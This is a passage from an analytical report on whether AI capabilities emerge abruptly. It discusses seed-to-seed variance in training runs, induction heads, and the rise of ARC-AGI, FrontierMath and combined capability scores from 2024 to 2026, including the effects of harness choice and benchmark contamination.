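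Later work looks for abrupt changes that are too small or too rare to appear in the overall loss. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) argue in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* that such changes happen throughout training. They measure the loss on each example separately, then split its change by the direction in which the weights moved. Examples whose loss falls at the same time and along the same direction probably rely on the same new skill.

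They tried this on a model learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the examples by their loss curves alone separated them only by which digit of the answer the model was predicting. Grouping them by direction as well revealed the skill of carrying a digit, which the loss curves alone had hidden. The quantization model is based on hidden jumps of this kind.

However, Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough by the point where improvement accelerates most, and even a gradual curve has such a point. Their method is better at finding which examples share a skill than at proving that the skill arrived suddenly. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* offers weaker evidence of the same kind. Its model has only 3.6 million parameters and was trained on Shakespeare one character at a time. The model's word statistics changed abruptly as its output turned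 from fragments into whole words, but the loss curve does not show this change.

### Why a proponent of a threshold can accept all of this

Induction heads show that ordinary training, which adjusts weights in small steps, can produce a broadly useful mechanism in a short time, so a gradualist would be wrong to claim that this never happens. Olsson and colleagues note that dangerous behaviour could also emerge abruptly.

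The formation of induction heads did not lead to a burst of general competence. They form early in training, in transformers with as few as two layers, and the models that have them range from nearly useless to very capable. The loss curve steepened briefly and then flattened again. If every broad mechanism behaved like this, models would pick up useful mechanisms at various times, and no single one would be cause for concern.

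Someone who expects a generality threshold can reply that copying is the wrong kind of mechanism to cause a takeoff. Soares expects the important change to be in how well a system forms beliefs and uses them, and an induction head does neither. Ruthenis would probably see it as a good example of his slots, since it is a fixed rule that accepts any token and builds no new concepts. For him, a model full of induction heads is still below the threshold, so he would expect no takeoff.

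The formula for when induction heads form does not predict when another mechanism would form, either. Aoyama and colleagues leave open whether other abrupt changes in pre-training are also independent of model size. Induction heads cause a visible bump in the loss only because text is so repetitive, so a mechanism that is useful less often could form just as suddenly and leave no bump.

This reply is consistent, but induction heads show only that a sudden, broadly useful change is possible. They provide no evidence that a more general one is coming. A mechanism that is more abstract than copying and absent below some size would help the proponent more. Function vector heads are the nearest candidate in this work. They were weak in the smallest Pythia model, which Yin and Steinhardt suggest may be too small to form them. But they were also weak in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and their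 strength showed no clear trend with size across the 12 models.

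## The same model trained many times from different random starts

Almost every published scaling curve has one training run at each size. The random seed sets a model's starting weights and the order of its training data, and a different seed would have produced a different model, with very different results on some skills. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) reports fine-tuning the language model BERT 100 times on the same data to judge whether one sentence implies another. On an ordinary test, the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On harder questions with subject and object swapped, such as whether a doctor visiting a lawyer implies that the lawyer visited the doctor, they scored from 0% to 66%. Chance may therefore also produce some of the jumps between sizes on scaling curves.

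### Failing and succeeding runs

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* tests this idea on small transformers. In the counting task, a model receives two numbers and writes out every number from the first to the second. In the addition task, it adds two long numbers, writing the answer backwards with the help of position markers. For counting, the researchers trained models on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested them on 60. For addition, they trained on up to 35 digits and tested on 40. At each model size, they trained 250 models on counting and 200 on addition, each from a different random start.

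At many sizes, the scores fell into a low cluster and a high one. The researchers also drew a separate scaling curve for each seed and rated it by BIG-bench's breakthroughness and linearity formulas. On the counting task, seed 93 gave one of the most abrupt curves possible and seed 205 gave a nearly straight line, with the same data and settings. Whether a developer reported an emergent ability or steady progress would have depended on which of these seeds they used.

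Seed 93 has no special advantage, because the same seed gives unrelated starting weights to models of different sizes. Each point on a curve is therefore a separate random draw, and the curve jumps when the run at one size falls in the failing cluster and the run at the next size falls in the succeeding one.

### Why one run per size shows a jump

Suppose that 10% of training runs succeed at a small model size, 40% at a medium size and 90% at a large size. A successful run scores 100% and a failed one scores 0%. The average score over many seeds then rises gradually, from 10% to 40% to 90%. A developer who trains only one model at each size will probably see a sudden jump from 0% to 100%.

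| Small, medium, large | Probability | What the curve seems to show |
|---|---|---|
| Fail, fail, succeed | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 48.6% | The ability emerges at the large size |
| Fail, succeed, succeed | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 32.4% | The ability emerges at the medium size |
| A larger model fails after a smaller one succeeds | 10.0% | Scale makes the model worse |
| All fail | 5.4% | The ability needs a still larger model |
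| All succeed | 3.6% | The ability was there from the start |

The developer has an 81% chance of seeing a clean jump and no chance of seeing the gradual rise. If two developers each trained the same three sizes, there is a 31% chance that both would see a clean jump but at different sizes. Luck may therefore partly explain why model families in the 2022 catalogue gained the same ability at different scales, although those families also differed in their training data.

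The addition results resemble this example. The most common score jumped at one size, while the average over all runs rose more gradually. The share of runs that scored above 20% grew steadily through the jump, and so did the average score of those runs. The jump in the most common score marks only the size at which successful runs begin to outnumber failed ones.

A larger model can also look worse on average because fewer of its training runs succeed. On the counting task, the successful runs kept improving as the researchers widened the network, but for a while there were fewer of them, so average accuracy fell before recovering.

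### What stays abrupt

Both tasks use exact match, which can create a jump by itself, so the researchers also scored addition by loss. For each answer $x$ in the test set $X$, they took the highest loss on any single token, then averaged over answers:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \max_i \ell_i(x)$$

They used the loss on the worst token because an average over tokens would hide a single mistake. If 39 tokens of an answer have a loss of 0.01 and one has a loss of 4, the average is only 0.11. Worst-token loss is still a strict measure, but it has no pass/fail threshold. With this measure, the two clusters remained on addition, while the failing cluster became more spread out on counting.

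The two-cluster pattern appeared abruptly as the models grew. No run of the smallest addition models could handle numbers longer than those it had trained on. A cluster of highly successful runs appeared when the network reached three layers or, in a separate series, two attention heads per layer. On the counting task, one-layer networks were nearly perfect at the lengths they had trained on but failed on longer sequences, however wide they were.

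The researchers interpret this point as the minimum capacity for the skill. It is a real threshold in scale, well below the size at which most runs succeed. A scaling curve with one run per size will therefore usually show an ability first appearing at too large a size, and an unusually lucky small model may have it at a smaller size than expected. However, layers come in whole numbers, so nobody can train a model with between two and three layers to see whether the change is gradual. The threshold also applies to only one narrow skill.

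Larger models can fail more completely than small ones. In a third experiment, with 80 random seeds per setting, networks learned to turn statements into questions. The correct rule turns "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question by moving "does" to the front, but a network can wrongly learn to move the first auxiliary verb, "doesn't". Three-layer networks mostly scored around 70%, following neither rule consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule.

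### Eighty copies of Qwen2.5

Pre-training a large model 80 times would cost too much, so the researchers approximated it with Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. They replaced the weights in the final attention layer and the output layer with random ones, then continued training the whole network on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. For each mixture, they made 80 copies of the half-billion-parameter model, each with different random weights in those layers.

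When MMLU questions were 5% of the mixture, most copies scored near 0%. At 10%, one cluster stayed near 0% and another scored 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 copies scored at about chance level or better. Making the model larger had a similar effect. At the 10% mixture, every copy with 1.5 billion parameters scored at about chance level or better.

A score near zero is well below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model was not giving a valid letter. Copies in the upper cluster had learned to answer with a letter, and only those well above 25% had also recovered some knowledge of the subjects. This supports the earlier evidence that jumps on MMLU owe a lot to a narrow exam skill.

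The clusters also appeared in the loss on MMLU questions, where a statistical test for more than one peak gave $p < 0.001$. But the copies' training loss formed a single smooth peak, so a developer who looked only at that loss would not have known that only some copies could answer the questions.

The 80 copies started with nearly all the same weights, taken from a network that had already learned to answer MMLU questions, so they are not independent models. The experiment therefore shows how much results vary when a model relearns a skill, and gives only indirect evidence about learning it for the first time.

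### Skills that arrive at random times

The Pythia models provide better evidence on independent runs. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) trained nine new copies of each of the five smallest, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, which with the originals gives ten seeds per size. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* then used these models to determine when each run gained four simple skills: copying a string, repeating a phrase from earlier in the text, continuing a numbered pattern, and working out which of two named people received something.

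For each skill, they used a single prompt and looked for the first saved copy of the model that gave the right next token the highest probability. On the copying task, some of the smaller models never succeeded, while all ten seeds did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. The successful runs learned the task at different times, with larger models learning it earlier on average. In individual runs, the probability of the right token also rose abruptly, so the jump does not depend on counting only the top choice.

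To find the cause, the researchers compared the first saved copy that had the skill with the one saved just before it. They replaced each attention head's pattern (how much weight it gives to each earlier token) in the earlier copy with the same head's pattern from the later copy, and changed nothing else. Doing this for the 16 most influential heads gave the earlier copy most of the later copy's ability on that prompt.

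This is stronger evidence than a match in timing. The earlier copy could already use the right information once it attended to the right place, so it lacked the right attention pattern. But the two copies are usually only 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so the intervention brought the skill forward by less than 1% of training. The researchers also picked the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt, which makes a large effect more likely. When they compared several prompts for the copying task in the 410-million-parameter models, the sets of influential heads overlapped by 23% on average, compared with 5% for heads chosen at random. The mechanism is therefore only partly shared between prompts, even within one simple task.

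Why should a larger model be luckier? The researchers suggest that each head searches separately for a useful pattern, so a model with more heads has more chances to find it. If each of $H$ heads finds the pattern with probability $h$, the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - (1-h)^H$$

With an invented value of 5% for $h$, the probability of success is 34% for 8 heads, 56% for 16, 81% for 32 and 96% for 64. It rises smoothly even though each run either finds the pattern or misses it.

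Experiments on artificial data fit this explanation. In one task, each output bit depended on a few of the input bits. Models with more attention heads reached a lower loss, and models whose heads were biased towards the right bits learned almost immediately. In another task, models had to apply a rule to neighbouring cells in a row. When the row was 512 cells long, they made no progress in 10,000 steps, but learned the task at once when their heads were biased in a similar way. The researchers caution that their Pythia models all have fewer than a billion parameters and that the skills they tested are simple, so more complex abilities may behave differently.

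Some skills vary much less between seeds. In the single-author preprint *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 identical two-layer transformers on an artificial language. All 30 gained the copying ability that comes from induction heads between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so the slowest run took only 1.31 times as many steps as the fastest. The head that records the previous token, which induction heads rely on, formed about 975 steps earlier. The order in which the runs formed this head predicted almost perfectly the order in which they gained the copying ability (a rank correlation of 0.977).

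Outcomes that look random from outside the network may therefore be partly predictable from inside it, but only if researchers already know the mechanism. Howe also built a language in which recording the previous token is useful in itself. In that language, the warning sign appeared in all ten runs that had no way to gain the copying ability. Also requiring an early improvement in behaviour removed these false alarms.

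### What a single run can show

The Pythia developers considered training several seeds of each model but decided against it. *Pythia* (2023) estimates that 25 seeds would have cost about 10 million US dollars in compute, and those models are tiny by current standards. Frontier developers usually train one run per scale, so they cannot tell whether a jump in performance is real or due to a lucky seed.

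A failure in a single run is also weak evidence. If a model of some size has a 90% chance of gaining an ability, about one run in ten will still fail. By the usual 95% standard, one failure rules out only success rates above 95%, while 250 failures in a row would rule out rates above about 1.2%. A flat stretch on a frontier scaling curve is therefore not enough to show that models of that size cannot gain the ability.

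Pre-training loss is also a weak predictor of which runs will generalize well. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) compares 278 models that differ only in their random seeds. After fine-tuning, their generalization scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, and only 15 models reached 0.30. Models with lower loss tended to generalize better, but loss accounted for only 17% of the variation. Two of those 15 models were among the 27 with the lowest loss, about as many as a random choice of 27 would include. Du and colleagues found that loss predicts benchmark scores across model sizes. It is much less useful for predicting which of two models of the same size will generalize.

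Luck matters less for broad benchmarks, which average over many skills. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their starting weights. At the end of training, the standard deviation of their scores ranged from 0.1 to 2.0 percentage points on the ten tests compared in detail. Van der Wal and colleagues also found that accuracy was mostly stable between seeds, though models of the same size agreed only moderately on individual answers. A 30-point rise on a varied benchmark is therefore hard to attribute to luck alone, unless the whole benchmark depends on one narrow skill.

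MMLU may be such a case. The ten models trained by Madaan and colleagues still scored near chance when they had to answer by letter. The researchers also trained a single model with 13 billion parameters. After about 800 billion tokens, both its accuracy and the probability it gave to the right answer jumped. Because they trained this model only once, it is unknown how far a different seed would have moved the jump.

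### Whether unrelated skills succeed together

Training the same model from many random starts would allow a direct test for a generality threshold. If one general ability underlies skills in unrelated fields, each trained model should either succeed in all of them or fail in all of them. If the skills are separate, a model's success at chess should be little help in predicting its success at translation.

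Suppose that 40% of 100 seeds succeed at chess and 40% at translation. If the skills are independent, about 16 seeds will succeed at both. If a single cause decides both, 40 will. Writing $p$ for each success rate and $p_{\text{both}}$ for the share that succeed at both, the correlation is

$$\phi = \frac{p_{\text{both}} - p^2}{p(1-p)}$$

which is 0 in the independent case, 1 in the fully shared case, and 0.5 if 28 seeds succeed at both. Even ten seeds could separate the extremes, because independent skills would agree on all ten only 0.14% of the time.

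Scores on unrelated skills can be positively correlated across seeds because some runs go badly overall. Two of the 410-million-parameter runs that van der Wal and colleagues examined had sudden spikes in their loss and ended with lower average scores across four benchmarks. Researchers should therefore compare seeds with similar loss. They should also vary the answer format, because a shared format can link scores too.

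Nobody appears to have run this test on skills from unrelated fields. The closest experiment is in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), where researchers took five copies of BERT, pre-trained from different seeds, and fine-tuned each one 20 times. They gave the 100 models 12 tests designed to expose weaknesses such as relying on shared words or being thrown off by spelling mistakes. Scores on two versions of the same test had a correlation of about 0.8, and scores on tests of negation and word overlap had a correlation of about 0.5, but for most other pairs the correlation was close to zero. This looks more like a collection of separate skills than one ability, but every test was about whether one sentence implies another, and the 100 models came from only five pre-training runs.

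The existing sets of seeds are poorly suited to a broader version of this test. The four skills in the Pythia experiment all depend on attending to the right earlier token, and the same small models are at chance on harder tests of science and logic. The tests of the 7-billion-parameter models cover mathematics, programming and general knowledge, but the models scored only 4% on GSM8K and differed so little that noise could hide any correlation. Researchers would need many seeds at a size where each of several unrelated skills appears in some runs but not in others. If the skills were independent there, that would be evidence against a shared cause at that size, but general ability could still have a minimum capacity that only larger models reach.

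## ARC-AGI scores from 2024 to 2026

The largest benchmark jumps of recent years came from commercial models whose size, data and training method all changed between releases, so they don't show the effect of scale alone. They are still a useful test of transfer to tasks a model never trained for. The AI researcher François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI benchmarks to measure such transfer, and the best scores on all three versions have risen from near zero to above 95%.

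### What the three tests ask

Chollet published ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 along with a paper that defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, up to 30 cells by 30. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The tasks need no language or specialist knowledge, only basic ideas such as objects and simple geometry. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical paper for the newest version, Chollet thought the tasks would measure generalization because each one is unique, so memorizing old ones should not help, and has too few examples for statistical pattern-matching.

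ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format as ARC-AGI-1 but harder rules, often with several steps. People take about 300 seconds on an average task, compared with 30 seconds on ARC-AGI-1.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to explore, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to get there. Of the 135 games, 25 are public and 110 are private. The designers made the private games harder than the public ones and unlike them.

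ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the tests, says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that some people can solve each game, not that a typical person can solve them all. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two completed it on their first attempt.

### The record

GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model and used less compute. It scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium, and at most 2.9% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025).

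*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports 37.6% for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 54% for a system that used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to improve its own solutions repeatedly. Google reported 84.6% in February 2026. A commenter on Hacker News pointed out that this score came from the semi-private tasks, which ARC Prize sends to developers' servers during testing, not from the fully private set.

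The first ARC-AGI-3 scores were all below 1%, and scores stayed there for months. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. The next table shows the main results. Its two September entries are listed separately by harness, the software that controls what a model sees and remembers between turns.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
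|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 preview | 75.7% | – | – |
| April 2025 | o3, as released | 53% | 2.9% | – |
| February 2026 | Gemini | – | 84.6% | – |
| March 2026 | Opus 4.6 | – | – | 0.50% |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| 24 July 2026 | Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter | – | – | 99.9% |
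| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.46% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

The October and November figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which does not name the harness. Its 99.95% for GPT-6 Astra matches the Provider Adapter result, so the later scores are probably not comparable with 62.7%. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 reached 97.72% in November, so three developers had nearly solved the benchmark within eight months of its release. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that users were still finding faults in GPT-6.2 Astra, which had scored 100%.

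Nobody could have predicted the rise from that spring's flat scores, but predicting it was easier by July. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, listed scores of 0.43%, 1.5% and 7.8% for successive leading models and remarked that if the trend continued, models would saturate the test by the end of the year, which they did.

### How the scoring exaggerates the jump

ARC-AGI-3 gives graded credit, but the score falls steeply as the model takes more actions. If a person needs $h$ actions to finish a level and the model needs $a$, the model scores $(h/a)^2$, with a cap slightly above 1. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person therefore gets 25%. ARC Prize also stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as the person, so a solution that needs more than that scores nothing.

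Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15, and a player must finish each level to reach the next. A model that played the first level of every game perfectly and then got stuck would score 6.7%. The leading models of March 2026 scored well below that, so they mostly failed even the introductory levels.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a model solves each level it reaches with probability $p$, always as efficiently as a person. Its expected score on a five-level game is

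$$\frac{1}{15}\sum_{l=1}^{5} l\,p^{\,l}$$

| Chance of solving each level | Expected score | Model with a similar score |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5% | 0.5% | Opus 4.6 |
| 42% | 7.9% | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 70% | 30% | Opus 5 |
| 88% | 63% | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness |

From one model to the next, the score rises by 7 points, then 22, then 33, while the chance of solving a level rises by about 35 points, then 28, then 18. These probabilities are only illustrative, because real levels get harder within a game and models waste some actions. They suggest that the scoring rule explains the apparent acceleration but not the improvement itself. Going from solving roughly one level in fifteen to seven in ten within four months is still very fast.

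Small differences between scores near zero mean little. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that Opus 4.6 scored 0.25% at the benchmark's launch, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.37%. At that time, ARC Prize measured models against the second-best of ten human players. By April it had switched to a more typical good player, and Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%.

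### New versions as a test of transfer

Each new version of ARC-AGI tested the leading models on a kind of problem they had not yet practised, much like the experiment Ruthenis's commenters wanted, and the models did badly. o3 fell from 53% on ARC-AGI-1 to 2.9% on ARC-AGI-2, which had the same format but more complicated rules. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and less than 8% on ARC-AGI-3. A model that had gained a general ability to handle new problems should have dropped much less.

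However, ARC Prize designs each version to be easy for people and hard for current AI, so low starting scores partly reflect how the tasks were chosen and can occur even when models have improved. In December 2024, Chollet said early testing suggested that o3 might score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2 even with a great deal of compute. The drops in score show that the models still had wide gaps in ability, but they don't measure how well the models would handle new problems chosen at random.

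Models improved faster on each new version of ARC-AGI. They took five years to reach 75% on ARC-AGI-1 and 11 months to reach 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, scores on the Standard harness rose from under 1% to 62.7% in a little over five months. This pattern would be expected if general ability were improving, but developers also gave the later versions far more attention, and ARC Prize had released a preview of ARC-AGI-3 in July 2025.

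Results from smaller models suggest that skill at ARC-AGI-2's grid puzzles is partly separate from skill at ARC-AGI-3's games. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3 in November 2026. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81%, while Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% and 72.44%. Differences in harness may account for some of the gap on ARC-AGI-3.

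### Where the gains came from

**Training models to reason.** Four years of larger models trained mainly to predict text added only five points on ARC-AGI-1. Chollet concluded that adding compute to GPT-4 could not have produced o3's result. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the latest models without a reasoning stage still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. This is good evidence that the first jump came with a change of method. Reasoning models owe much of their skill to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. But OpenAI did not publish an otherwise identical version of o3 without this training, so nobody outside the company can say how much it contributed. Chollet speculated that o3 searches through many possible chains of reasoning with the help of a second model that judges them.

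The o3 preview scored 75.7% with 6 attempts per task, at about $26 per task, and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, at about $4,560. Using 172 times as much compute cut the failure rate roughly in half, from 24.3% to 12.5%. More compute helped, but it can't explain the later record, because prices fell. A forum post, *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), gives 75% on ARC-AGI-1 for Gemini 3 Pro at about $0.49 per task, roughly one-fiftieth of what the o3 preview cost at that score.

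Astra allows a cleaner comparison because ARC Prize ran the same model at six levels of reasoning effort. On the Standard harness it scored 17.5% at low effort, 38.6% at medium, 54.8% at high, 59.3% at the next setting and 62.7% at the maximum. Each increase in effort added less than the one before, and the ability did not appear suddenly at any level. However, the model scored 35.2% with reasoning turned off, about twice its low-effort result, so scores did not always rise with effort.

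ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses for running the games. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter, a model also keeps its hidden reasoning from turn to turn and compresses long conversations using its developer's method. Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter with reasoning turned off, 34 points higher than its score on the Standard harness at maximum effort.

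OpenAI had complained in July about the settings used in official testing. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes GPT-5.6 Sol finishing all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first level in official testing. The company had changed only two settings, which let the model retain its reasoning and compress old context. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it leaves out such settings to keep comparisons fair.

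The harness explains the gap between 62.7% and 99.9%, but not the rise from 7.78% to 62.7%, because both of those scores came from models running on the Standard harness.

A harness can also contain human solutions. In a test before launch, Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one game by itself and 97.1% with a harness that researchers at Duke University had built around a few public games. On another game it scored 0% either way, because the harness contained strategies that suited some games and not others. The Provider Adapter is more general, since it only preserves memory. Strands Agents, a maker of agent software, claims in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* that its harness raised Opus 5's score from 30.16% to nearly 100%, but this is a vendor's figure for its own product.

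Preserving Astra's reasoning between turns raised its score from 35.2% to 96.7% at the same effort setting. Proponents of a generality threshold expect this kind of jump when developers supply a last missing component. But the gain came on one kind of game, in which most of the task is remembering what earlier moves revealed. Nobody has shown that the same change greatly improves a model's performance in chemistry or law.

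OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public ARC-AGI-1 training tasks. The released o3 had no such direct training and scored lower, but it was also a different model with less compute. In a Gemini 3 test on ARC-AGI-2, the prompt represented colours as numbers without a key, yet 3 appeared as green and 6 as magenta in the model's reasoning. ARC tasks use the same coding, so the model had almost certainly seen many of them.

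The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how training could raise scores without any direct leak of test questions. A developer can ask a model to invent puzzles like those in the test, check its solutions automatically, train on the successful reasoning, and repeat the process millions of times. The test puzzles are then new to the model but similar to ones it has practised. ARC Prize believes this happened with the first two versions of the benchmark, either on purpose or incidentally. The method is less likely to work on ARC-AGI-3 because the private games are unfamiliar. ARC Prize's analysis of Astra shows no sign of such training but cannot rule it out.

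### Mathematics and expert knowledge in the same months

Scores in different fields showed some sign of rising together in December 2024. XAGI Labs' *o3 solves AIME, GPQA, Codeforces, makes 11 years of progress in ARC-AGI* summarises OpenAI's announcement, in which o3 also raised the score on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult, unpublished mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, from 2% to 25%. Coloured grids and advanced mathematics have little in common, but a program can check the answers to both, so one new training method could plausibly have improved both.

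Scores on Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest section, have since risen by more than 90 points. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) gives the best score at its launch in July 2025 as about 5%. Astra scored 97.6%, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. Between the two results, Epoch AI replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, published in June 2026 as part of an update that fixed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Part of the rise comes from these repairs, because a correct solution would previously have scored nothing where the answer key was wrong. The repairs probably don't account for most of it, since the errors affected fewer than half of the problems.

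Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 2.9% to 95% between April 2025 and September 2026, much the same period as the rise in mathematics scores. This is probably the best evidence since the language models of 2022 that different abilities improve at the same time, and it supports the idea of a threshold. But two mathematics scores fourteen months apart don't show a sudden jump, because performance may have improved in about half a dozen steps, as it did on ARC-AGI-2.

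Scores on other tests changed much less when Astra arrived. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which includes software development tasks, Astra scored 57.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 37.3%, but Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had scored 55.8%, so Astra improved little on the best existing model. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a critical look at the launch figures, reports that Astra came last among the models in OpenAI's own tables on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions across many academic subjects. An exam of specialist knowledge may test different abilities from a game, but a sudden gain in general ability should not leave a model behind its rivals on it. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, also stayed close to its earlier trend.

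### How ARC Prize, OpenAI and critics interpret the scores

ARC Prize has twice called a result a step-function change, for the o3 preview in 2024 and for Astra in 2026, meaning that the new model had done far better than its predecessors. Both times it added that the model was not artificial general intelligence. Chollet's reason for o3 was that it still failed some very easy tasks. ARC Prize's reason for Astra was that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

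ARC Prize also admitted that it had been wrong to expect AI to need many more actions than people even when it won, because AI would have to explore more. Instead, leading models tended either to fail to understand a game or to understand it and play about as efficiently as a person. On the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

OpenAI presents ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath Tier 4 as saturated. *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, as saying the model effectively reached human parity on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI argues that a test always measures a model together with the software around it, so the Provider Adapter result fairly measures what customers get. ARC Prize partly accepted this and now reports both the Provider Adapter and Standard harness results, but it regards the Standard harness as the like-for-like comparison.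 It thinks a future AGI should be able to win with that harness too.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes the many reports, including TNW's own, that compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% without saying that the two models had run on different harnesses. The improvement was eightfold on the same harness, rather than the thirteenfold implied by those scores. noze questions Astra's 100% score on a cybersecurity benchmark. Astra scored 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities, so some of its perfect score may have come from familiarity with known flaws.

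### What the jumps say about a threshold

Of the five signs, transfer has the most support here. Astra won private games the first time it played them, without instructions, which few people in 2025 would have expected from a language model. But the games all share a format and a small set of controls, so going from one to another is a much smaller step than going from software to bioengineering, the kind of step Soares has in mind.

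The check with a continuous metric is incomplete. An answer on ARC-AGI-1 or 2 counts only if every cell in the grid is right, and the largest grids have 900 cells. If mistakes were independent, a model with 99% accuracy per cell would have almost no chance of getting a grid that size right, and a model with 99.9% accuracy would have a 41% chance. Mistakes are rarely independent, because a model that has found the rule usually gets nearly every cell right. But scores for partly correct grids would show whether models were getting closer during the years when they scored near zero.

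Evidence of a common internal cause is indirect. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 translated games into algebra and formulated equations for reflections, which ARC Prize's testers had not seen a model do before. Six weeks later Astra was doing something similar, with one short line of its notes recording the turn, its position, that it was carrying nothing and that it was facing west. Building a compact, accurate model of a situation and then planning with it is close to what Soares means by good thinking, and it would be useful in most fields. But ARC Prize had seen less precise versions in other models, so this ability may have developed gradually. A model's notes also don't show the mechanism inside the network.

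A benchmark on which the best score is 100% cannot show whether the faster gains will last. As in the toy model, harder tasks would help, and ARC Prize is already considering tests of open-ended innovation. In 2024, Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. This criterion deals with the problem of selection because it depends on designers trying to find such tasks and failing. Designers have succeeded twice since then, with ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. If they succeed a third time, and models that had solved everything before the new test again start near zero, that would suggest that the gains of 2026 were narrower than they looked.

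## Combined measures of capability since 2023

A generality threshold should change the pace of progress in many fields at once, and even a sharp jump on a single benchmark cannot show this. Two broader measures are Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one score, and METR's time horizon, which rates models by the length of the tasks they can finish. Progress on both measures sped up in 2024.

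### How the index merges benchmarks

Epoch AI builds the index from 41 benchmarks, because models sooner or later max out any single one. The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a steepness $a_b$. The model's expected score is

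$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Epoch has the results and works backwards to the values that reproduce them best.

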